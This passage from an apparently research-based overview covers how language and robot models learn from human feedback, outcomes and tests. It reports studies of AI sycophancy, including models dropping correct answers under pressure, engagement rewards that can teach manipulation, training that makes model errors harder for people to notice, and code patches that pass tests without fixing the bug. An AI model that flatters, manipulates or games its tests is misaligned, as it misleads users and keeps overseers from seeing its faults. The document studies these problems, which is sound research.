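The preference for agreement was modest in the first two datasets and almost absent from Community Alignment, and much of it concerned claims that were true. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people like flattery and models learn it from them. Some of their data are consistent with that explanation, however. When Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered wrong, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points, a larger margin than for true factual claims. In Community Alignment, the margin on such claims was slightly negative. The datasets differed in their participants, instructions and answers, and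 any of these differences could explain the contrast.

When two answers in Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. Training could magnify this modest preference, as it can magnify a 60% majority among raters. But real answers also differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these preferences, so the effect of training on them is unknown.

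They trained a small Llama model with an AI rater and found that written criteria can increase sycophancy. They picked 20 values likely to favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude write a rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting a user's factual errors, although nobody had asked for that. After training on rubrics that emphasized these values, the model agreed when it shouldn't have in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics that favored the opposite. Replacing users with an AI rater therefore doesn't remove the incentive to flatter if the criteria equate kindness with agreement.

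Measurements of sycophancy in finished models are hard to compare. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 test on medical and mathematical questions in which models were sycophantic in 58.2% of cases but abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in only 14.7%. The ELEPHANT test measures whether a model validates people and accepts their account of a personal conflict. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that Gemini was the most sycophantic of several models on SycEval, which tests agreement on facts, and the least sycophantic of them on ELEPHANT. A developer could easily train away one kind of sycophancy and leave the other in place.

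### What flattery does to the people who get it

People seem to penalize an assistant for being candid. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or extremely sycophantic, and also tested it without these instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed version 59.6% and the extremely sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the four versions or got its comments on their emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others.

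However, they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary model was already quite agreeable. This suggests that training on users' ratings would make a candid model more agreeable, but that the effect might eventually level off. The version people talked to also didn't significantly affect how often they changed their opinions or the quality of their final emails.

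Sycophancy's effects on decisions are milder than many researchers expected. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices about matters such as investing, sharing money and forecasting share prices. Each person said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without it. Of 249 experts, 10% had predicted that much convergence and 82% had expected the two sides to move apart.

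This is probably because slanted advice still contained useful facts and some counterarguments. A version told to be more sycophantic brought people together less, though it didn't drive them apart, and people found it less useful and enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and saw no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

Other studies have found harm in more personal settings. According to Naveed and Fain, Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic assistant made people in interpersonal conflicts more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this study compared a sycophantic assistant with one built to resist sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better with no assistant. A person choosing an investment also has less need to feel in the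 right than someone who has just fought with a sister, and may take a counterargument more calmly.

### Learning from some reactions and not others

If only about half of real feedback applies to other people, a developer could try to sort it before training. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SLIFT, which splits each feedback message into separate points and compares each one with the original request. If every answer that fully satisfies the request also satisfies the point, the point is a fix, such as a factual correction. If only some do, it is an optional refinement, such as using an analogy from cooking. If none do, as with a sudden request for a poem, the point teaches the model nothing about the original task.

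SLIFT builds fixes into the model's default behavior and trains a separate component to decide when a refinement is worth adding. With one 14-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on a test with simulated feedback from 49.8 to 53.2, compared with only 51.1 when fixes and refinements both went into the default behavior. With feedback from real conversations, the win rate on new requests rose by only about one point. The simulated users were much easier to learn from, since 97.0% of their tasks came with relevant, specific and actionable feedback, compared with 50.4% of the tasks with real users. Many results on learning from conversation come from simulated users, and this difference is a reason to expect smaller gains from real ones.

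Politeness also makes reactions harder to sort. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had very small models work for simulated users by day and trained them each night on the attempts that users seemed to approve. "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" sounds like approval but reports a failure. When the program reading the reactions counted such remarks as successes, three of five copies of the shopping model collapsed. With a better version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, four of five copies stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for the first two weeks. They then slowly declined, apparently because clear verdicts were too rare to learn from.

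Interpreting users' reactions more accurately can't provide information the users don't have. In Kongsilp's customer-service tasks, customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had made the change they wanted. The program read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs of the shopping model, models trained on a higher share of failures tended to perform worse at the end (rank correlation −0.81).

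Waiting for the outcome would help here, as it does with hindsight feedback. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But it is hard to find a long-term measure that doesn't reward a model for making itself hard to leave. Meta optimized its character models for engagement over a week, and the best version raised one measure of engagement depth by 19.4%. More conversation may mean that people enjoyed themselves, or that a lonely user found it harder to stop. A reward based on continued use doesn't distinguish between the two, so it can teach a model to manipulate people even if no one at the company wants that. Asking people a month later whether some advice worked, or whether they regret the time they spent, would come closer to measuring what matters, though fewer people would reply.

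Personalization offers a use for the other half of the feedback. The request for vegan pasta shouldn't change an assistant's answers to everyone, but the assistant could store it in that user's profile. However, a model can also infer from the profile what the user would like to hear. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short description of the user before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. They suggest withholding the profile when a task calls for factual correction. An assistant could then use someone's diet to choose a recipe, but would not see their politics when checking a statistic.

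Profiles and shared training both raise privacy questions. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers, and a model trained on those conversations may repeat parts of them to strangers, a risk Liu and colleagues also mention. Training a small model on the user's own phone, the setting Kongsilp has in mind, would keep the conversations there. But each model would then learn from only one person, with no other users' complaints to offset that person's preference for being agreed with.

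## Can human feedback teach a model to act in the world?

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes a person's opinion of a proposed action from the result of taking it. In an example similar to theirs, a baker can read a cake recipe and say whether it looks good, or someone can bake the cake and say how it tastes. Both judgments come from people, but only the second depends on how the cake turned out. The difference matters more as models move from writing answers to running code, making bookings and controlling robots. A rater who sees only the proposed action has to predict its result, and the model learns from that prediction whether or not it is right.

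### A ceiling on discovery

Reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton call such opinions "prejudgment" and argue that they limit what a model can achieve, because it can't discover a better strategy if its raters don't recognize it as better. Suppose a model proposes two cake recipes equally often, one standard and one with an odd extra step. A baker who reads them scores them 7 and 4, but people who eat the cakes score them 7 and 9. If the baker's scores are the reward and β is 1, the exact solution for RLHF favors the standard recipe by e³, or about 20 to 1. With the tasters' scores, it favors the odd recipe by e², or about 7 to 1. Asking more bakers to read the recipes wouldn't help if they all have the same expectations.

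The same applies to reasoning. A model trained to match the experts of 300 years ago might explain a physical problem in Newton's terms, and it would need experiments to find where Newton's theory fails. Silver and Sutton also point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. It then generated about 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

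Silver and Sutton sometimes make the stronger claim that models trained on human feedback can't go beyond existing human knowledge. That seems too strong, because people can often recognize good work they couldn't have produced. A reader can pick the better of two stories without being able to write either. Models trained on human feedback are therefore limited by what raters can recognize, which is sometimes well beyond what raters can do themselves.

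### People still choose what counts

As an alternative, Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which come from the effects of an action. A language tutor could learn from its pupils' exam results, and a system that designs materials could learn from the measured strength of its materials. People can also supply grounded rewards by reporting effects they have experienced, such as whether a headache went away. Hindsight feedback from a customer who has used a product is a reward of this kind.

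One fixed measure wouldn't suit every user, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second model that selects and combines measures to fit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

reward = w₁ × steps + w₂ × hours of sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate

The assistant learns to increase this reward, while the user's reactions adjust the weights. If the assistant keeps urging a user with a sore knee to walk farther, the user's complaints should lower w₁. A small amount of human feedback could then guide much more extensive learning from measurements.

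One objection is that people still make the important choices. Someone has to decide that steps are a good measure of fitness and how much knee pain the extra fitness is worth. A grounded reward can also be bad. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, visits and likes, and a user's thumbs-up is just as real an event. Yet OpenAI's reward based on thumbs-up clicks seems to have helped make GPT-4o more likely to flatter users. User satisfaction, which is supposed to correct the weights, could go wrong in the same way.

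Silver and Sutton acknowledge that their approach doesn't guarantee good behavior, and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. They hope that people will notice problems and adjust the reward before an agent does much harm. This depends on the harm being visible early and still reversible.

*"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, predicts that ordinary debugging will deal with dishonesty in systems like OpenAI's o3, because developers can penalize lying and cheating much as they reward a correct answer in mathematics. It expresses more concern about future systems in which reinforcement learning plays a far larger part. Even with current systems, though, someone has to notice a lie before developers can penalize it, and Wen and colleagues showed that training can make errors harder for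 people to notice.

### Learning from consequences in a text world

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, tested an early version of learning from consequences. They put Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters, in a simulated room described to it only in text. It had six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up", and goals such as unlocking a door with the key of the right color. They took the goals and the programmed test of success from BabyAI, a platform for studying how programs learn language. The environment supplied the result of each command and a reward for reaching the goal, and nobody rated individual moves.

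The model reached its goals about 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after roughly 600,000. A version without the language pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. Learning from text therefore worked well with learning from consequences. The model started with a good idea of what to try and found out what worked by acting in the environment.

Carta and colleagues also compared trial and error with imitation on the simplest task, walking to a named object. They trained two more copies of the model, each on 400,000 recorded moves. One copy learned from the moves of the model trained by trial and error, and the other from those of a program that never failed.

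| How the model learned | Success with familiar objects | Success with invented names |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 82% | 74% |
| Imitating the trial-and-error model | 69% | 70% |
| Imitating the perfect program | 73% | 63% |

Imitating a perfect program was evidently not enough to make the model perfect. One likely reason is that the program never made a mistake, so its records didn't show how to recover from one. But the differences are modest, and each result averages only two training runs.

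The model's skill also depended heavily on the words it had practiced with. New object names hardly affected its success rate, but replacing commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", cut it to 12%. In French the model succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 30% for choosing commands at random. This doesn't settle what a word needs in order to refer to something, but the model did learn to use these commands, within narrow limits, without a camera or a body.

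### Judging progress instead of whole attempts

A program can easily check whether a door is unlocked, but checking whether an agent has followed the instruction "set a cup down near you" is much harder, because people disagree about what counts as near and can phrase the request in many ways. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind therefore used human judgments to train agents in a simulated 3D playroom (*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022).

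The agents first imitated recordings of people carrying out one another's requests. Raters then watched videos of episodes and clicked whenever they saw the player make progress or suffer a setback. They made about 5.1 million such marks. Comparing two whole episodes would have been difficult, since the rooms and requests differed, so the reward model learned to compare two moments in the same episode:

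P(later moment is better) = σ(U(later) − U(earlier))

Here U is a score for how well the episode has gone so far. The reward for each step was the change in this score:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

The rewards over an episode add up to the final score minus the initial score. An agent therefore gains nothing by repeatedly picking up and dropping a cup if each drop lowers the score by as much as the pickup raised it. In this experiment, people determined whether each movement helped, but its effects came from the simulated room.

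When people gave the trained agent instructions in live sessions, they judged 89% of the interactions successful, about 93% of the success rate for human players. Agents that had learned from programmed rewards on six simple tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with people. This result shows that a programmed reward can be a poor substitute for human judgment if it covers too little of what people want, though a wider range of programmed tasks might have narrowed the gap.

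Abramson and colleagues also repeated the whole process with a tower-building task. After two rounds, the agent did better than human players in their test, although all its rewards came from a model of human judgments. This is direct evidence that people can train a system to outperform them at a task when they can recognize success but don't always achieve it themselves.

The method had two weaknesses. Training replayed recorded instructions, so an agent could not ask a question and learn from the answer. Raters also judged one moment at a time, so they might mark taking down a crooked tower as a setback, even if that was the only way to build a straight one.

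### Advice in words

A sentence can explain why something went wrong, while a mark only shows when it did. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, using a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect colored shapes. Only the teacher could see how many points each kind of shape was worth. After every round, the teacher could write whatever they liked.

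The researchers built programs that worked out the hidden values from these messages. Each program estimated how positive a remark was and which shapes it concerned, then looked for values that fit:

positivity of the remark ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is the share of the remark that concerns the first kind of shape, and w₁ is how much the teacher values that shape. If the learner has just collected two blue squares and a yellow circle, "Good job" gives two thirds of the credit to blue squares and one third to yellow circles. "Yellow is bad" doesn't mention blue squares, but it identifies the problem exactly.

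The best program earned 42.8% of the possible points over ten rounds, compared with 44.3% for human learners, who, unlike the program, could see their scores. It treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise, and shapes the teacher didn't mention as less important. These assumptions about how people usually talk helped considerably even in a simple game, since a similar program without them earned 34.7%.

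The best program learned the most from descriptions of the shapes. In new rounds it earned 58.2% of the points after learning from descriptions, 50.4% after praise and criticism, and 31.7% after remarks about what it should have done. A remark such as "Top left would have been better" is of little use once the shapes have moved. The programs received no points as a reward, so they learned what the shapes were worth only from the teacher's words. The game supplied the shapes and a record of what the learner had collected.

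People can also give a system facts it cannot get any other way. In *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making*, Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) had a language model turn field reports into safety limits and rewards for a simulated rescue robot, without training the model further. The model remained 91% to 100% accurate when the person reporting corrected themselves partway through, while simpler pattern-matching programs fell to 20% to 36%. The reports made the robot safer but not faster at gathering information. To gather information faster, it needed predictions about where to look, based on the results of its earlier searches.

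### Correcting descriptions of images

An image gives a rater something to check an answer against, even if the model takes no action. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct a model's image descriptions instead of choosing between two. If the model had given the wrong time on a clock, the person replaced the time and left the rest alone. The 1,400 descriptions averaged 64 words and needed between two and three corrections each. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, and most of the others positions and numbers.

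The researchers trained the model with a version of DPO that gives corrected words extra weight. It replaces the usual log probability of an answer with

(1/N) × [sum over unchanged tokens of log π + γ × sum over corrected tokens of log π]

N is the number of unchanged tokens plus γ times the number of corrected ones. In a description with 60 unchanged tokens and 4 corrected ones, the corrections normally make up about 6% of the total weight, but 25% with γ = 5. This weighting gives the model much more precise information about what to change than an ordinary preference label does.

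In a human evaluation, the share of answers with invented objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, and the share with any invented detail fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. The corrections may not account for all of the improvement, because Yu and colleagues also trained the model on human-written answers to questions about images and stopped cropping the training images. Cropping can remove objects that the text mentions.

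A model can also reduce its errors by mentioning less. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less*, Lee (2026) examined another image model, LLaVA-1.5, and four versions of it that had been preference-trained with AI feedback or automatic methods. The original named 3.2 kinds of object per description on average, and the trained versions named 2.1 to 2.8. Lee then made the original stop sooner by raising the probability of the token that ends a description. For three of the four trained versions, this alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement when the original and the trained version mentioned the same share of the objects actually in the image.

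Lee didn't test a model trained on human corrections. The informativeness score GPT-4 gave Yu and colleagues' model rose from 33.4 to 40.0, which is some evidence that the model hadn't just become more cautious. But its score on a separate test of detailed descriptions fell from 79.7 to 75.3.

### Robots need both corrections and results

Recent robot training combines human corrections with the results of the robot's own attempts. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It learned to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. A person took over when the robot was making a mistake, and the robot refined the details on its own. People also had to judge the results and reset the scene after each attempt. A program can detect success in a simulated room, but a person usually has to check whether real laundry has been folded correctly.

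The authors of *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, adapted this method as a comparison for their own. Every video frame before the end of an attempt earned −1, success earned 0, and failure earned a further penalty. A second model learned to predict V, the total reward still to come. To judge a movement, training looks 30 frames ahead:

advantage = −30 + V(30 frames later) − V(now)

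If V rises from −200 to −150 over a 30-frame movement, the advantage is −30 − 150 + 200 = 20, because the robot got 50 frames closer to finishing while using 30. Training marks the movements with the highest advantages as good ones. In this version, it also marks every human correction as good, whatever its advantage.

That last rule assumes that people correct robots well, which isn't always true. According to *ROVE* (2026), people controlling a humanoid robot often hesitate or make mistakes because its body and hands are hard to operate. *ROVE* therefore uses results to learn which corrections to imitate. *BEE* (2026) instead keeps a robot closer to people's corrections in the parts of a movement where those corrections agree. If people all choose the same height for a gripper but very different angles, for example, the robot follows their corrections more closely on height than on angle.

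*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses a map of situations from successful and failed attempts to weight each short sequence of movements by how much closer it brings the robot to success. Robots trained this way reached 91% success on precise tasks after a few rounds, without anyone rating their progress. Human corrections supplied movements the robot might rarely have tried, and the outcomes showed which of them helped.

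### Training on results in code and tool use

Software is easier to check than a household task such as laundry. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a bug report, writes a patch, runs the project's tests and uses the error messages to revise its work. The test results help the agent within a single attempt, and developers can later train the model using records of which attempts succeeded. People wrote both the bug report and the tests that the computer runs to produce these results.

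A common training method called GRPO has the model try the same task several times and compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass the tests and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, each successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more probable. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them, much like the small model that never produced Clay and colleagues' movie quotation. In the basic method, every action in a successful attempt receives the same credit, even if it wasted time.

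In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied what models gain from such training. Their tasks included programming, calling software tools, querying databases and crossing a grid of ice with holes in it. The table shows how often Qwen3 4B solved a task at least once in eight attempts when allowed either a quarter of the usual number of turns or the full number.

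| Task | Turns allowed | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | A quarter | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| Programming | All | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| Calling tools | A quarter | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| Calling tools | All | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| Querying databases | A quarter | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| Querying databases | All | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

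Ordinary training helped when the model had plenty of turns, but not when it had few. To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared the original and trained models' next actions in identical situations. The trained model's action was better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those on the ice. But after the researchers inserted a mistake, it was better in 67.3% and 65.7%. The training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors.

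A model that recovers from its mistakes can finish many more tasks, even if its first tries are no better. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right on the first try 80% of the time. With no spare turns to fix mistakes, it finishes 11% of tasks (0.8¹⁰). If it has time to fix 40% of its mistakes, each step eventually succeeds 88% of the time and it finishes 28% of tasks. If it fixes 70% of them, it finishes 54%.

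Most of the trained model's individual actions were also ones the original model could plausibly have taken. But the original model was far less likely to produce a whole successful sequence of them, and it didn't catch up when given more attempts. Training may therefore have added the ability to reliably combine steps the model could already take, which bears on the debate over whether post-training creates abilities or brings out existing ones.

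Being able to recover from mistakes doesn't help much if the first one deletes a customer database. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the number of turns during training and telling the model how many it had left. With fewer chances to retry, getting early steps right mattered more. This improved results under tight turn limits without making them worse under generous ones. But the models still practiced in test environments where a bad action only lowered their reward, so someone has to decide which actions need permission in a real system.

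### Where tests are enough and where they are not

Suppose an online shop's checkout crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. A developer adds a test that places an order for someone called O'Brien and checks that it goes through. A model can write four patches, and training gives a reward of 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing it. With β = 0.1, the exact solution gives these probabilities:

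| Patch | Passes the test? | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the crash but loses the order | No | 20% | Almost 0% |
| Works only for the name O'Brien | Yes | 10% | 12.5% |
| Removes apostrophes from all names | Yes | 50% | 62.5% |
| Keeps names as customers typed them | Yes | 20% | 25% |

The test rules out the first patch but can't distinguish between the other three, so training leaves those three in the same proportions as before. Testing more names easily catches the second patch without anyone reading it, because D'Angelo's order will still crash. Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs with a similar fault, which passed two simple tests but failed others.

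The third patch is different because no order crashes. Whether it is wrong depends on what the shop and its customers want. O'Brien may be annoyed to receive a parcel addressed to "OBrien", but a shop whose label printer can't handle apostrophes might prefer this patch. A person has to decide. If they reject the patch, a developer can add a test that the stored name matches what the customer typed, and the fourth patch's probability rises to almost 100%. One complaint can then improve every later attempt.

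Other objections are harder to turn into tests. The developer who maintains the checkout may find a patch too confusing to change safely, or the owner may have wanted to replace the whole form. The model could ask about these before it starts, but rewarding it only for passing tests can discourage it from asking. The first complaint about a misspelled name might also arrive weeks after the patch passed every test, so the shop needs a way to get such complaints to the people who write the tests.
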